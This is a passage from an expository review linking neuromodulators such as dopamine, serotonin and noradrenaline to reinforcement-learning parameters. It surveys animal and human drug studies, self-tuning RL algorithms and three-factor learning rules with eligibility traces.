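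Over the whole group, the drug did not reliably raise the score (737 points on the drug, 702 on the placebo). Among the half who had scored lower in the first session, the score rose from 444 on the placebo to 523 on the drug, a marginal result. The higher-scoring half did not change. The clearest benefit came more than ten trials after a reversal, when the low scorers chose correctly 74% of the time on the drug and 69% on the placebo. By then they had learned the new odds and mainly had to avoid overreacting to bad luck. The fitted model was consistent with this, with misleading outcomes given less weight when the odds were less predictable.

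Both experiments suggest that catecholamines affect how well people match α to their surroundings. Neither shows whether dopamine or noradrenaline is responsible, because the drugs raise both. The effects also depend on baseline performance, so a drug's average effect is unreliable. A dose that helps poor performers and leaves good ones unchanged will have an average effect that depends on who volunteers.

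### Serotonin and learning from surprise

Most of the animal evidence on α concerns serotonin, which Doya had assigned to γ. *An effect of serotonergic stimulation on learning rates for rewards* (Iigaya, Fonseca and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed data from mice choosing between two water ports. One port was richer than the other, and the richer side switched every 50 to 150 trials. On some trials, a second of light activated the serotonin neurons as the mouse entered the port. Averaged over all trials, stimulation had no effect on which port the mice preferred.

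The effect appeared when Iigaya and colleagues separated choices by the pause before them. After a pause of less than about seven seconds, mice mostly repeated a win and switched after a loss, as if they were relying on memory of the last trial. After longer pauses, their choices reflected dozens of earlier outcomes, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Outcomes that had coincided with stimulation had more influence on these choices, and the fitted learning rate, α, was higher for stimulated trials. Only four mice had light-sensitive serotonin neurons, and Iigaya and colleagues caution against relying too heavily on the exact values from one of their model fits. Still, the split suggests why other experiments may have missed an effect on α, since changing the learning rate would not affect choices based only on the last outcome.

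If serotonin affects learning, serotonin neurons should carry information about when to learn. Grossman, Bari and Cohen (2022), in *Serotonin neurons modulate learning rate through uncertainty*, looked for this in mice choosing between two spouts whose chances of giving water changed every 20 to 35 trials. They first found that the mice switched quickly when the better spout's chance fell from 90% to 10% and the other's rose to 90%. The mice switched more slowly when the odds changed to the same values but the better spout had started at only 50%. A model with fixed learning rates couldn't reproduce this difference.

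Their alternative keeps a running average of the size of recent prediction errors, ignoring the sign, as its measure of expected uncertainty. An error well above this average counts as unexpected uncertainty and raises α for outcomes that are worse than predicted. Learning therefore speeds up after a failure at a 90% spout, where failures are rare, but a real drop in the odds is harder to detect at a 50% spout, where failures are routine.

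The 2020 preprint reports that, between trials, the firing of 35 of 66 serotonin neurons followed the model's expected uncertainty. Brief changes in firing when the outcome arrived also followed unexpected uncertainty. Grossman and colleagues then gave three mice a drug that silenced their serotonin neurons through an artificial receptor. The difference between the two kinds of switch shrank, as the model predicts if α can no longer adapt. The drug had no such effect in four mice without the receptor. The sample of three treated mice is small, but the model predicted this specific change rather than a general decline in learning.

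These results don't fit Yu and Dayan's scheme, in which acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty and noradrenaline signals unexpected uncertainty, because serotonin neurons tracked both. However, Yu and Dayan define expected uncertainty for a single cue, whereas Grossman and colleagues define it for the animal's outcomes in general. In a simpler task with a single spout and no choice, 28 of 41 serotonin neurons again tracked expected uncertainty, but the mice's behaviour gave no sign that their learning rate varied.

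*Activity patterns of serotonin neurons underlying cognitive flexibility* (Matias, Lottem and colleagues, 2017) also links serotonin to worse-than-expected outcomes. The researchers trained mice on odours that predicted either water or nothing, then reversed which odours predicted water. Silencing serotonin neurons made mice slower to stop licking for an odour that no longer predicted water, but did not slow learning about an odour that had become rewarding. Separate recordings showed that serotonin neurons respond to both better-than-expected and worse-than-expected outcomes, so selective firing does not explain why silencing them affected only one kind of learning.

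Grossman and colleagues use their model to reinterpret the experiments on patience. An animal waiting for food, or poking an empty port, is continually learning that no reward has come. If activating serotonin neurons raises expected uncertainty, the animal learns this more slowly and gives up later, with no change in γ. This would explain the direction of Lottem and colleagues' result, which a higher γ does not. But it also implies that stimulation slows learning, while Iigaya and colleagues found that stimulation speeds it up.

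Timing may account for part of the conflict. Iigaya and colleagues stimulated serotonin neurons for one second around the outcome, when natural firing tracks surprise. Lottem and colleagues stimulated them throughout the visit, which may be more like raising background firing. Neither closely copies the natural signal, because uncertainty raises firing in some serotonin neurons and lowers it in others, whereas light activates them together.

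None of these experiments manipulated acetylcholine, the chemical Doya assigned to the learning rate, α. They do show that other neuromodulators can affect that rate.

### Separating exploration from learning

Any claim about one fitted parameter depends on the others, and α and β are particularly hard to separate. For example, two learners start with both options valued at zero, and each wins a reward of 1 from the left one. The first has α = 0.2 and β = 5, so its left value rises to 0.2, which the softmax rule multiplies by 5. The second has α = 0.5 and β = 2, so its left value rises to 0.5, which the rule multiplies by 2. The product is 1 in both cases, so both choose left next with a probability of 73%.

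More trials separate the two learners, though slowly at first. After a second win on the left, their probabilities of choosing left are 86% and 82%, a gap about as large as the sampling error in 200 such choices from each learner. After ten wins in a row, the probabilities are 99% and 88%, because both values have nearly reached 1 and only β still matters. Losses also help separate the learners. If a loss follows the first win, the probabilities are 69% and 62%. When an experiment stops early, or each person's parameters are fitted from a few dozen choices, the estimates can easily show a change in α when β has changed, or opposite changes in both when neither has changed.

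Doya's assignment of β to noradrenaline has this problem and another. Methylphenidate and methamphetamine raise dopamine as well as noradrenaline, and the dopamine could plausibly be what changes exploration instead. *Believer-Skeptic Meets Actor-Critic*, a theoretical paper on the basal ganglia (the group of brain structures that includes the striatum), links dopamine in the striatum to how variable an animal's actions are.

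Blocking dopamine could also make choices look more random without changing β. If the blockade made each reward register at half its size, the learned values would halve too. Fitting a softmax model with full-sized rewards would then give an estimate of half the true β, just as a lower gain can be mistaken for a lower β. An experiment to show that noradrenaline sets β must therefore change noradrenaline without changing dopamine, and establish that the learned values have not shrunk.

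The softmax rule also treats all exploration as noise, but some of animals' exploration is not random. The rats whose learning rates varied within blocks also tended to choose options whose value they were less sure of. Fitting a model without a term for this preference would count some of those choices as random and give an estimate of β that is too low. Similarly, *Believer-Skeptic Meets Actor-Critic* describes an experiment on human reaching movements in which variability and learning rate rose together in uncertain periods. Variability increased only in aspects of the movement that mattered for the task. If exploration and learning speed rise together, a chemical that controlled either one could appear to control both.

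### Human drug studies taken together

*Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans* (Mkrtchian, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 68 studies of dopamine and 39 of serotonin, all placebo-controlled experiments with healthy adults. The effects below are standardised mean differences, in which 0.2 means that the drug moved the average score by a fifth of a standard deviation. A negative number for discounting means that people gave more weight to rewards that required waiting or effort. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

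| Component | Raising dopamine | Raising serotonin |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from, or sensitivity to, reward | 0.26 (0.11 to 0.40) | No clear effect |
| Vigour in pursuit of reward | 0.32 (0.11 to 0.54) | No clear effect |
| Learning from, or sensitivity to, punishment | No clear effect | 0.32 (0.05 to 0.59) |
| Discounting for delay or effort | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.01) | −0.35 (−0.67 to −0.02) |

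The effects are modest, and some depend on how Mkrtchian and colleagues classified the drugs. They treated drugs that block a chemical as having the opposite effect to drugs that boost it. They also reversed the expected effect of some low doses, which are thought to act mainly on the receptors through which dopamine neurons inhibit their own activity. Without this reversal, their conclusions about dopamine's effects on reward learning and discounting changed, but their conclusion about vigour did not.

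Dopamine's effect on reward learning fits the prediction error account, and its effect on vigour fits Niv and colleagues' proposal about tonic dopamine. Serotonin reduced discounting, which fits Doya's proposal, but dopamine did too. Mkrtchian and colleagues suspect that dopamine does this by raising the perceived benefit of a reward, and serotonin by lowering the perceived cost of getting it. Their data could not settle this, partly because the serotonin studies tested only delay, while some of the dopamine studies also tested effort.

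The table does not support a strict one-to-one mapping, because each chemical affects more than one component and discounting responds to both chemicals. The effects are still uneven, and they divide most clearly between reward and punishment. Doya's three parameters don't capture this distinction, since a single α applies to both good and bad surprises. The mouse experiments are consistent with this division, with serotonin mattering most for learning from outcomes that are worse than expected. A mapping closer to this evidence would need at least two learning rates, one for each sign of δ.

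The meta-analysis provides much less evidence about α and β. Most of the studies reported performance rather than fitted parameters, so its categories combine learning with sensitivity (how strongly the size of an outcome counts). In simple models, sensitivity multiplies values just as β does and is equally easy to confuse with α. The few dopamine studies that fitted both learning rate and sensitivity showed no clear pattern. In the few such serotonin studies, the drug raised the estimated learning rate for punishment and lowered the estimated sensitivity to it. The drug may have had both effects, but a trade-off between the two fitted values would produce the same pattern.

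Doya no longer ties serotonin to γ alone. In a 2021 review, he and his colleagues suggest that it signals how much time and how many resources an animal has. An animal with plenty of time can afford to look further ahead, learn gradually and explore, so more serotonin should mean a higher γ, a lower α and a lower β. They call this a conjecture and acknowledge that many observations conflict with it. Schweighofer and colleagues found that discounting changed but learning speed and the variability of choice did not change significantly. In Iigaya and colleagues' mice, stimulation raised α instead of lowering it.

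## Artificial agents that adjust their own learning parameters

Engineers can use Doya's idea whether or not serotonin or noradrenaline sets learning parameters in brains, because an artificial agent needs suitable parameters either way. The agent can vary a parameter, check whether it gets more reward, and keep the changes that help. This trial and error is slow but assumes little. The agent can respond immediately if it instead calculates the parameter from a measurement of its situation, such as how uncertain it is, but the formula it uses can be wrong.

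### Trial and error on the parameters

Schweighofer and Doya chose trial and error in *Meta-learning in Reinforcement Learning* (2003). They started from an existing way of training a single artificial neuron, which adds noise to the neuron's output and shifts the output in the direction of the noise if the reward rises. They applied the same procedure to α, β and γ:

1. Add a small random amount to the parameter and keep it there for a while.
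2. Keep two running averages of reward, one over the medium term and one over the long term.
3. Change the parameter's base value by step size × (medium-term average − long-term average) × noise.

Suppose β has a base value of 2 and the noise is +0.5, so the agent acts with β = 2.5. The medium-term average rises to 0.62 while the long-term average is 0.58. With a step size of 2, the base value increases by 2 × 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.04. If the noise had been −0.5 and the medium-term average had dropped to 0.54, the noise and the difference between the averages would both be negative, so the base value would again increase by 0.04.

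The rule doesn't depend on a theory of what β does, so it works equally well for α and γ. It adjusts all three using one signal, the difference between the two averages. Schweighofer and Doya suggest that the phasic and tonic parts of dopamine firing could carry this signal. They tested the algorithm on a control task and on a simulated decision task in which each button press determined both the immediate reward and the next stimulus. The algorithm found suitable parameter values in both static and changing environments.

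The algorithm's main weakness is that reward changes for many reasons besides its perturbations of the parameters. If the rules of the task change and reward collapses, the algorithm moves each parameter in the direction opposite to its latest perturbation, which is as likely to be wrong as right. These errors cancel out only over many perturbations. With rewards of 0 or 1 at even odds, a perturbation that raises the average reward by 0.02 stands out from chance only after about 600 trials. The effect of a change in γ takes even longer to detect, because the agent must first relearn its values.

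The algorithm also adds five constants. Two set the time spans of the averages, and the other three set the size of the noise, its duration and the step size. Those three are specific to each parameter, so an engineer who tuned α, β and γ separately would have to choose eleven constants instead of three. Schweighofer and Doya ask whether these constants need a "meta-meta-learning" algorithm. They argue that they don't if the same constants work for many tasks, because someone (or evolution) can then choose them once.

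That reply is reasonable, but the calculation above shows its limits. The averages have to be long enough to smooth out noise in the rewards and short enough to follow changes in the environment. Constants that suit a task whose rules last for 10,000 trials will fail in one whose rules last for 100. The algorithm therefore requires rough knowledge of how noisy and changeable the task is, instead of precise knowledge of the right β. This is an improvement because the same rough knowledge covers many tasks, though not all.

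Doya later returned to the problem with Elfwing and Uchibe. Their *Online Meta-learning by Parallel Algorithm Competition* (2017) runs several learners at once with noisy parameters. Each learner maximises discounted reward, but the method selects the learners that do best on the overall goal of the task. This separation matters particularly for γ, because changing γ also changes how discounted reward is calculated. An agent therefore could not fairly compare values of γ by its own discounted rewards.

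### Calculating the parameters from uncertainty

Lee and colleagues take the other approach. Their Doya-DaYu agent puts the combination of Doya's theory with Dayan and Yu's into practice. For each action it estimates its own ignorance, E, and the noise in the outcomes, A. It then sets

α = E / (E + A)

β = 1 / (E averaged over the actions)

Suppose the outcome noise A is 4, and a change of context raises E from 1 to 4 for every action. The learning rate α rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and β falls from 1 to 0.25. If the best action is worth 4 more than the only alternative, the agent picks it 73% of the time instead of 98%. A single change thus makes the agent both learn faster and explore more, consistent with Doya's theory.

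The formula for α closely resembles the Kalman filter, a standard method for combining an old estimate with a noisy measurement. In the filter's simplest version, each observation reduces E to E × A / (E + A). Starting from E = 4 with A = 4, the values of E are 4, 2, 1.33 and 1, and the learning rates are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. The learning rate thus follows the 1/t schedule that suits an unchanging environment, and a rise in E restarts that schedule.

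The formula for β is less well founded because it depends on the units of reward. E is a variance, so multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies E by a hundred. The agent with E = 1 picked the better action 98% of the time. In the new units, the gap between the values is 40 and β is 0.01, so the agent picks the better action only 60% of the time, although the task is the same. The designer therefore sets a hidden constant in the formula by choosing the scale of rewards. Using the square root of E would remove the problem.

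Estimating the two uncertainties is also hard. Lee and colleagues train an ensemble of learners on the task, using the variance between the learners' estimates as E and a running average of squared prediction errors as A. Right after a change of context, prediction errors are large because the old estimates are wrong, but they enter the running average as if they were noise. If an arm's average payout drops by 4, squared errors rise by 16. A running average with a rate of 0.1 then moves A from 4 to about 5.6 after one outcome. If E is still 1, α drops from 0.2 to 0.15 when it should rise. The learners' estimates must diverge quickly enough to offset the increase in A.

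The test was a bandit task, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several "arms" that pay random amounts. The task had five arms, with average payouts between −5 and 5. Every 500 steps, these averages had a 40% chance of changing, so each set of averages lasted 1,250 steps on average. Lee and colleagues ran the task 210 times with different random seeds and measured regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best arm.

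The Doya-DaYu agent was compared with two others. One used softmax with α and β both fixed at 0.25, values chosen by grid search. The other, Discounted-UCB, adds a bonus to arms it has tried little, with older tries counting for less. Doya-DaYu had higher regret than these agents at the start of a new context, but lower regret by the end and in total. Its learning rate and temperature jumped at context changes and then decayed.

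Lee and colleagues also built two oracle versions. One received the true noise A, and the other received both the true A and a nearly exact E. The agent performed better with each addition, which supports the formulas and suggests that estimation is the bottleneck. Lee and colleagues tuned the baselines on the task but didn't tune Doya-DaYu, which favored the baselines. However, neither baseline adjusted its own α or β, which gave Doya-DaYu an advantage. The result shows that adapting these parameters beats using well-chosen fixed values in this task, but not that these formulas beat other ways of adapting.

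### A brain model that controls its own neuromodulators

Doya-DaYu's formulas are fixed, so the agent can't learn how much neuromodulation is worthwhile. *Dorsal anterior cingulate-brainstem ensemble as a reinforcement meta-learner* (Silvetti, Vassena and colleagues, 2018) presents a model that can. One module, representing part of the anterior cingulate cortex, learns which actions earn reward. A second module in the same region learns how strongly to boost the release of dopamine and noradrenaline. It treats the boost as another action, which can increase reward but carries its own penalty. Dopamine scales the reward signals, while noradrenaline scales the effort the model puts into a task.

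The learning rate comes from the model's locus coeruleus, which estimates volatility from the cortex's predictions and prediction errors. In one simulation the model chose between two options in three environments. The options were rewarded 70% and 30% of the time in the first and 60% each in the second, and these odds were stable, while in the third the odds kept changing. The learning rate rose only in the third environment, even though outcomes were least predictable in the second. Activity in the model's cingulate module peaked in the second. Earlier studies had found the same split in people. Pupil size, an indirect measure of locus coeruleus activity, followed volatility, and cingulate activity followed prediction errors.

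Silvetti and colleagues used a single set of constants for all their simulations, which ranged from bandits to physical effort and working memory. This supports the robustness reply better than results from two tasks do, though they designed the model with findings from these areas in mind. In their model, noradrenaline controls α rather than acetylcholine, so its success doesn't support Doya's specific mapping. *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency for learning and choice* presents a related design for the striatum, in which a "meta-critic" tracks how rich in reward the environment is overall and sets the dopamine level when the agent chooses.

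### Meta-gradients

Machine-learning researchers achieved similar control without drawing on biology. Schweighofer and Doya's agent tries a change in a parameter and waits for the result, whereas the agent in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018) uses calculus to compute the effect. It updates its weights on one stretch of experience using the current γ, then tests the new weights on the next stretch. Because the update is a formula containing γ, the agent can calculate how a slightly different γ would have changed the test result.

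Suppose an agent values a state at 1, receives no reward, and moves to a state it values at 2. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the first state's new value is 1 + 0.1 × (1.8 − 1) = 1.08. Raising γ by a small amount would have raised this value by 0.2 times that amount. If the test then indicates that the true value is 2, 1.08 was too low, so the agent raises γ slightly and repeats the process.

The designer fixes the test's reference discount factor. Otherwise, an agent could improve its score by lowering γ until there was almost nothing left to predict. Elfwing and colleagues selected by the overall goal for the same reason.

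Xu and colleagues tested the method on 57 Atari games, with the existing agent IMPALA as the baseline. The scores below are medians, where 100% is the level of a human player. "Human starts" begin each game at a point taken from human play, and "idle starts" begin it with a random period of inaction, as in training.

| Discount factor | Human starts | Idle starts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.99 | 144% | 192% |
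| Fixed at 0.995, after hand tuning | 212% | 257% |
| Adapted, with reference 0.99 | 233% | 281% |
| Adapted, with reference 0.995 | 268% | 276% |

Changing the discount factor γ by hand from 0.99 to 0.995 raised the score by about 65 points. Adapting γ with 0.995 as the reference value added a further 56 points on human starts and 18 on idle starts. The method therefore helped, but a manual search for a good fixed γ could provide much of the benefit.

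Xu and colleagues normally gave the current γ to the agent's networks as an extra input. When they left it out, the score on human starts fell from 268% to 183%, well below the hand-tuned baseline. This is probably because changing γ makes all the stored values wrong at once. By the 1/(1 − γ) rule, moving γ from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles the value of a steady reward. Networks that receive γ can learn the right values for each setting, so the agent can change γ without starting again. A brain that varied its own discount factor would face the same problem, so a global signal carrying that factor would need to reach the regions that store values as well as those that learn them.

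Xu and colleagues also allowed γ to differ between states. In a small artificial task where informative rewards alternated with pure noise, the method learned a high γ for the informative states and a low one for the noisy ones. In preliminary tests on Atari, separate values gave no significant benefit, so the main experiments used a single value for all states.

To save computation, the version of the method used for Atari considers only how γ affects the next update. In *Meta-Learning Strategies through Value Maximization in Neural Networks*, Carrasco-Davis, Masís and Saxe (2023) studied how such a short horizon can hurt learning. They used networks simple enough that they could calculate the whole course of learning in advance, and looked for the control signal that maximised total performance minus a penalty for control. When the signal set the gain of a single unit's weight, the best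 policy applied most control early, accepting a lower net reward at first in return for faster learning. When the signal set the learning rate, a longer horizon and a smaller penalty again justified more control. In a related test, in which they optimised a network's starting weights, looking one update ahead did substantially worse than looking several ahead. Nobody can yet do this calculation for a large network, so practical methods look only a short way ahead.

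### Fixed targets, menus and discovered rules

Soft actor-critic, an algorithm widely used for robot control, adjusts its temperature in a simpler way. It gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions somewhat random, and the temperature sets the size of that bonus. In the version Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues published in 2018 as *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, the designer picks a target level of randomness. The algorithm raises the temperature when actions are less random than the target and lowers it when they are more random.

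This method avoids the problem of units in the Doya-DaYu formula. If all rewards become ten times larger, the temperature rises until the actions are as random as before. But the target level of randomness doesn't depend on what the agent knows, so a sudden change in the rules does not by itself lead to more exploration. The method mainly keeps randomness near its target, which is unlike the role of noradrenaline in any theory described so far.

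Agent57, which Adrià Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues introduced in 2020, learns a family of policies, each with its own discount factor and its own weight on a bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations. A bandit algorithm chooses among these policies, favouring those that have recently earned the highest game scores. Early in a game's training, it can favour policies that explore more and give less weight to distant rewards, and later it can switch to policies that explore less and give distant rewards more weight. Agent57 was the first system to exceed the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games. Its design also avoids relying on stale values when the settings change, because the agent switches to a policy that has already learned with the new settings.

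Each method leaves something for the designer to choose.

| Method | What it adjusts | How it judges or calculates a setting | What the designer still chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schweighofer and Doya | α, β, γ | Medium-term against long-term reward | Time spans, noise, step sizes |
| Doya-DaYu | α, β | Estimated ignorance and noise | Ensemble size, averaging rate, reward scale |
| Meta-gradients | γ and other parts of the learning target | Performance on the next stretch of experience | Reference discount, learning rate for γ |
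| Soft actor-critic | Temperature | Distance from a target randomness | The target, α, γ |
| Agent57 | γ and the exploration bonus | Recent game scores | The menu, the bandit's settings |

The worry about endless layers of tuning, which the table seems to support, depends on whether the remaining choices carry over from task to task. Xu and colleagues chose the constants for their meta-learning on six Atari games and then used them unchanged on all 57, which supports the robustness reply. A follow-up, *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020), provides evidence against it. It used a meta-level learning rate of 0.0001 in one small demonstration and 0.01 in another that called for rapid learning. The constants seem to transfer between similar tasks but to need resetting for others.

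That follow-up replaced the formula for the learning target with a small recurrent network that takes the rewards, discounts and values as input and outputs the target. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues went much further and searched for a whole learning rule, training many agents in many environments and improving the rule with meta-gradients. The rule found on Atari outperformed hand-designed rules there and also did well on games not used in the search. The search no longer has to tune α or γ, because the discovered rule need not contain a quantity that corresponds to either.

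### What current systems use

Most systems in use adjust far less than these methods allow. Lee and colleagues observed in 2024 that nearly all agents that learn action values still explore by picking random actions at a rate that declines on a fixed schedule. They also observed that engineers usually choose the discount factor and learning rate by rule of thumb or by a compute-intensive search. Even Xu and colleagues' self-tuning agent lowered its main learning rate linearly to zero.

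Where developers have published the details, reinforcement learning for large language models follows the same pattern. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1 reports a learning rate of 0.000003 and a sampling temperature of 1 for the first version, R1-Zero. The team, not the model, lowered the temperature to 0.7 in a later stage of training R1 because higher values produced incoherent text. The leading laboratories publish little about such settings, so their newest systems may adjust some of them on their own.

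Almost all artificial agents adjust their own step sizes through an optimiser, the algorithm that converts errors into weight changes. Optimisers such as Adam and RMSProp scale each weight's step according to the recent size of that weight's gradients. This adjustment is local, with a separate scaling factor for each weight and no broadcast signal.

### When a fixed network seems to change its learning rate

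All the agents above have explicit learning parameters. Jane Wang and colleagues showed in *Prefrontal Cortex as a Meta-Reinforcement Learning System* (2018) that an agent can behave as though it has an adjustable learning rate without containing one.

The method depends on training across many related tasks. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of a household robot. Training it from scratch in each new kitchen would be slow and dangerous, so its makers train it in many kitchens until it can adapt quickly to any similar one. Wang and colleagues applied the method to a recurrent network, which feeds its activity back into itself and so can retain information from earlier steps. The network received its last action and reward as inputs. The researchers used ordinary reinforcement learning to adjust its weights over many tasks, then froze the weights.

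With its weights frozen, the network still learned new bandit problems. It tried the arms and settled on the better one, and its activity stored what it had learned. Its choices fitted a higher learning rate when the odds were volatile than when the odds were stable.

A single memory unit shows how this can happen. Suppose it stores an estimate m and updates it after each reward r by

new m = m + i × (r − m)

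This is the usual learning rule, with i in place of α. But i is now the activity of a gate, which the network computes from a running measure of recent surprise, u:

i = 1 / (1 + e^(2.2 − 2.2u))

The learning rate i is 0.10 when u is 0 and 0.50 when u is 1, so the unit learns five times faster after surprises. The two numbers in the formula, which represent the unit's weights, never change.

A researcher who fitted a model to this unit's choices would correctly report a higher learning rate, but would be wrong to conclude that its connections had become more plastic. Drug experiments invite the same mistake. If a drug halved the influence of surprise on the gate, i would be 0.25 instead of 0.50 at u = 1, and the fitted learning rate would halve through a change in gain alone. A change in gain could also explain the wider gap between volatile and stable learning rates that Cook and colleagues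 found with methylphenidate. Many results from mice that have been through hundreds of reversals could also arise without a change in plasticity, since long training on similar problems produces such a network. An experimenter could test this by blocking plasticity in the relevant circuit during a session. If a trained animal still adapted to a reversal, and did so faster in volatile periods, its neural activity would have to be producing the adaptation.

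Fitted parameters can mislead even when an agent has separate α and β. Lee and colleagues simulated an experiment on noradrenaline by adding a constant to the temperature of an oracle Doya-DaYu agent for stretches that spanned a reversal. During those stretches the agent chose correctly 57.6% of the time, compared with 78% without the change. The extra exploration did not reliably speed up learning, because it reduced the agent's uncertainty sooner and so lowered α. Exploration did speed up learning when they held α constant.

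In this agent, simulated noradrenaline directly sets only the temperature, but changing the noradrenaline level also changes the learning rate. An experimenter who expected only one fitted parameter to change would therefore reject Doya's mapping here, even though the agent's design follows it. To test the mapping fairly in animals, an experimenter would have to hold the animal's uncertainty constant or model how each parameter affects the information that sets the others.

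## Three-factor learning rules

A learning rate affects how much a system's connections change after an experience, but it doesn't determine which ones should change. Working out which connections led to a reward is called the credit assignment problem. Three-factor learning rules partly solve this problem. Under these rules, every synapse can receive the same signal, but only recently active synapses respond to it.

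### What Hebbian learning lacks

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection grows stronger when the neuron on one side repeatedly helps to fire the neuron on the other. The simplest rule of this kind is

Δw = α × pre × post

where Δw is the change in the connection's weight, and pre and post are the activities of the sending and receiving neurons. It is a two-factor rule because, apart from the constant α, the change depends only on those two activities. Many synapses are also sensitive to the order of firing. They typically strengthen if the sending neuron fires a few milliseconds before the receiving one and weaken if it fires just after, an effect known as spike-timing-dependent plasticity.

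*Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules* (Frémaux and Gerstner, 2016) illustrates the problem with an animal in a T-shaped maze. Some neurons in its hippocampus represent the junction, and some in its striatum represent the decision to turn left. Suppose the connections from "junction" to "left" and to "right" both have a weight of 0.5, and α is 0.1. If the animal happens to turn left, the "junction" and "left" neurons are active together and the weight between them rises to 0.6, whether or not there is food on that side. The animal is now more likely to turn left again, which raises the weight further, and it soon forms a firm habit of turning left regardless of where the food is.

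Hebbian rules also keep changing weights when there is nothing new to learn. In model networks, each repeated presentation of a familiar object alters the connections a little more, until the changes overwrite older memories. A signal that marked events as rewarding or novel could restrict learning to those events.

### Adding a third factor

Such a signal usually arrives late. The rat turns at the junction and finds the food a second or more afterwards, when the neurons that produced the turn have stopped firing. Three-factor rules therefore split learning into two stages. Joint activity first leaves an eligibility trace e at the synapse, which by itself changes nothing. A third factor M, such as a burst of dopamine, then converts what remains of the trace into a change in weight:

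Δw = α × M × e

The trace grows with each pairing and fades exponentially:

de/dt = H(pre, post) − e/τ

H is the Hebbian term, which measures joint activity, and τ is the decay constant. If a single pairing sets the trace to 1, a fraction e^(−t/τ) remains t seconds later. If τ is one second, dopamine that arrives one second after the pairing acts on 37% of the trace, and dopamine that arrives after three seconds acts on only 5%.

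In the maze, dopamine reaches both the "left" and "right" synapses. Only the synapse from "junction" to "left" has a trace, so only that one changes. The trace allows a signal with no information about individual synapses to change only some of them.

The third factor affects both the speed and the direction of learning. Doubling M has the same effect as doubling α, so a neuromodulator whose level is always positive can work as an adjustable learning rate. When M is negative, as δ is after a disappointing outcome, it weakens the synapses that were active before the outcome. Frémaux and Gerstner show that several kinds of learning differ mainly in what M represents.

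| Third factor M | What the rule strengthens |
|---|---|
| A positive constant | Whatever fires together, as in ordinary Hebbian learning |
| Reward | Joint activity that occurs shortly before reward |
| Reward minus its average | Activity that goes with above-average reward |
| Reward prediction error δ | Activity that comes before better-than-predicted outcomes |
| Surprise | Responses to new or unexpected events |

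The best decay constant, τ, depends on how long after an action the reward arrives. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, describe a baby who reaches for a bottle and succeeds on the third attempt. Suppose the attempts are a second apart and the milk comes one second after the last. With τ = 1 second, the successful attempt receives 67% of the total credit. With τ = 10 seconds, it receives 37%, barely more than either failure. With τ = 0.1 seconds, almost no trace of any attempt is left when the milk arrives. Gerstner and colleagues conclude that traces for learning simple actions should last roughly 0.2 to 2 seconds.

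### Evidence for eligibility traces

For decades theorists assumed that such traces existed, with little direct evidence of how long they last. Yagishita and colleagues (2014), in *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity of dendritic spines*, measured the effect of dopamine's timing in slices of mouse nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. Dendritic spines are small protrusions that receive excitatory input, and they grow when the synapse on them strengthens. The team used a laser to release the transmitter glutamate onto single spines and made the neuron fire three spikes 10 milliseconds later. They repeated this pairing ten times in about a second, added a 0.3-second burst of dopamine at various delays, and ran the sequence 15 times.

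Dopamine promoted growth only when its release began 0.3 to 2 seconds after the start of the pairing. A burst one second before the start or five seconds after it had no effect. Yagishita's doctoral thesis attributes this narrow window to chemistry inside the spine's branch. The neuron's spikes prime an enzyme that makes the messenger molecule cAMP. Dopamine that arrives while the enzyme is primed produces enough cAMP to start growth. At other times, a second enzyme clears the cAMP too quickly.

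Researchers disagree about whether this experiment revealed a true trace, which must outlast the activity that created it. Shindou, Shindou and colleagues (2018), in *A silent eligibility trace enables dopamine-dependent synaptic plasticity for reinforcement learning*, object that the dopamine arrived during the pairing. That is true of the 0.6-second delay, which had the largest effect. But the pairing lasted only about one second, and Gerstner and colleagues point out that dopamine still had a visible effect when it arrived a second after the pairing ended.

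Shindou and colleagues ran their own test in another part of the mouse striatum, with pairings that lasted a small fraction of a second. Dopamine released two seconds after each pairing strengthened the synapses by 27%, once a drug had blocked a separate process that weakens them. They detected no effect when dopamine was released two seconds before the pairing, at the same time, or four seconds after. These results fit the simple equation poorly, because its exponential trace is strongest immediately after the pairing. A trace that takes about a second to build up would fit better. But the evidence for this shape is weak, because each group contained only four to seven neurons, and the test statistic reported for the main comparison corresponds to a P value of about 0.05, not the 0.009 printed beside it.

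In the cortex, other neuromodulators act as the third factor. Gerstner and colleagues review slice experiments by He and colleagues, who found separate traces for strengthening and weakening synapses. Noradrenaline converted the first trace into strengthening if it arrived within about 5 seconds, but not after 10. Serotonin converted the second into weakening if it arrived within about 2.5 seconds, but not after 5.

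In *Norepinephrine potentiates and serotonin depresses visual cortical responses by transforming eligibility traces*, Hong, Mesik and colleagues (2022) then tested this in the visual cortex of living mice. They showed the mice alternating horizontal and vertical stripes, and used light to release a neuromodulator immediately after the horizontal ones. Noradrenaline increased the response to horizontal stripes and serotonin reduced it, while the response to vertical stripes stayed the same. Both effects disappeared when the team used peptides to detach the relevant receptors from their anchors at the synapse. However, when they imaged individual cells, serotonin weakened responses in anaesthetised mice but not in awake ones. The release always followed the stripes directly, so these experiments support retroactive conversion but don't measure how long the trace lasts in a living animal.

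The hippocampus doesn't follow the same rule everywhere. According to *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields*, slow plasticity in its CA1 region is inconsistent with rules that need the sending and receiving neurons to fire together. The paper models this plasticity with a trace that depends on the sending neuron alone, followed by an instructive signal. This leaves out one of the three factors, the receiving neuron's activity.

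### Dopamine and the circuit that produces it

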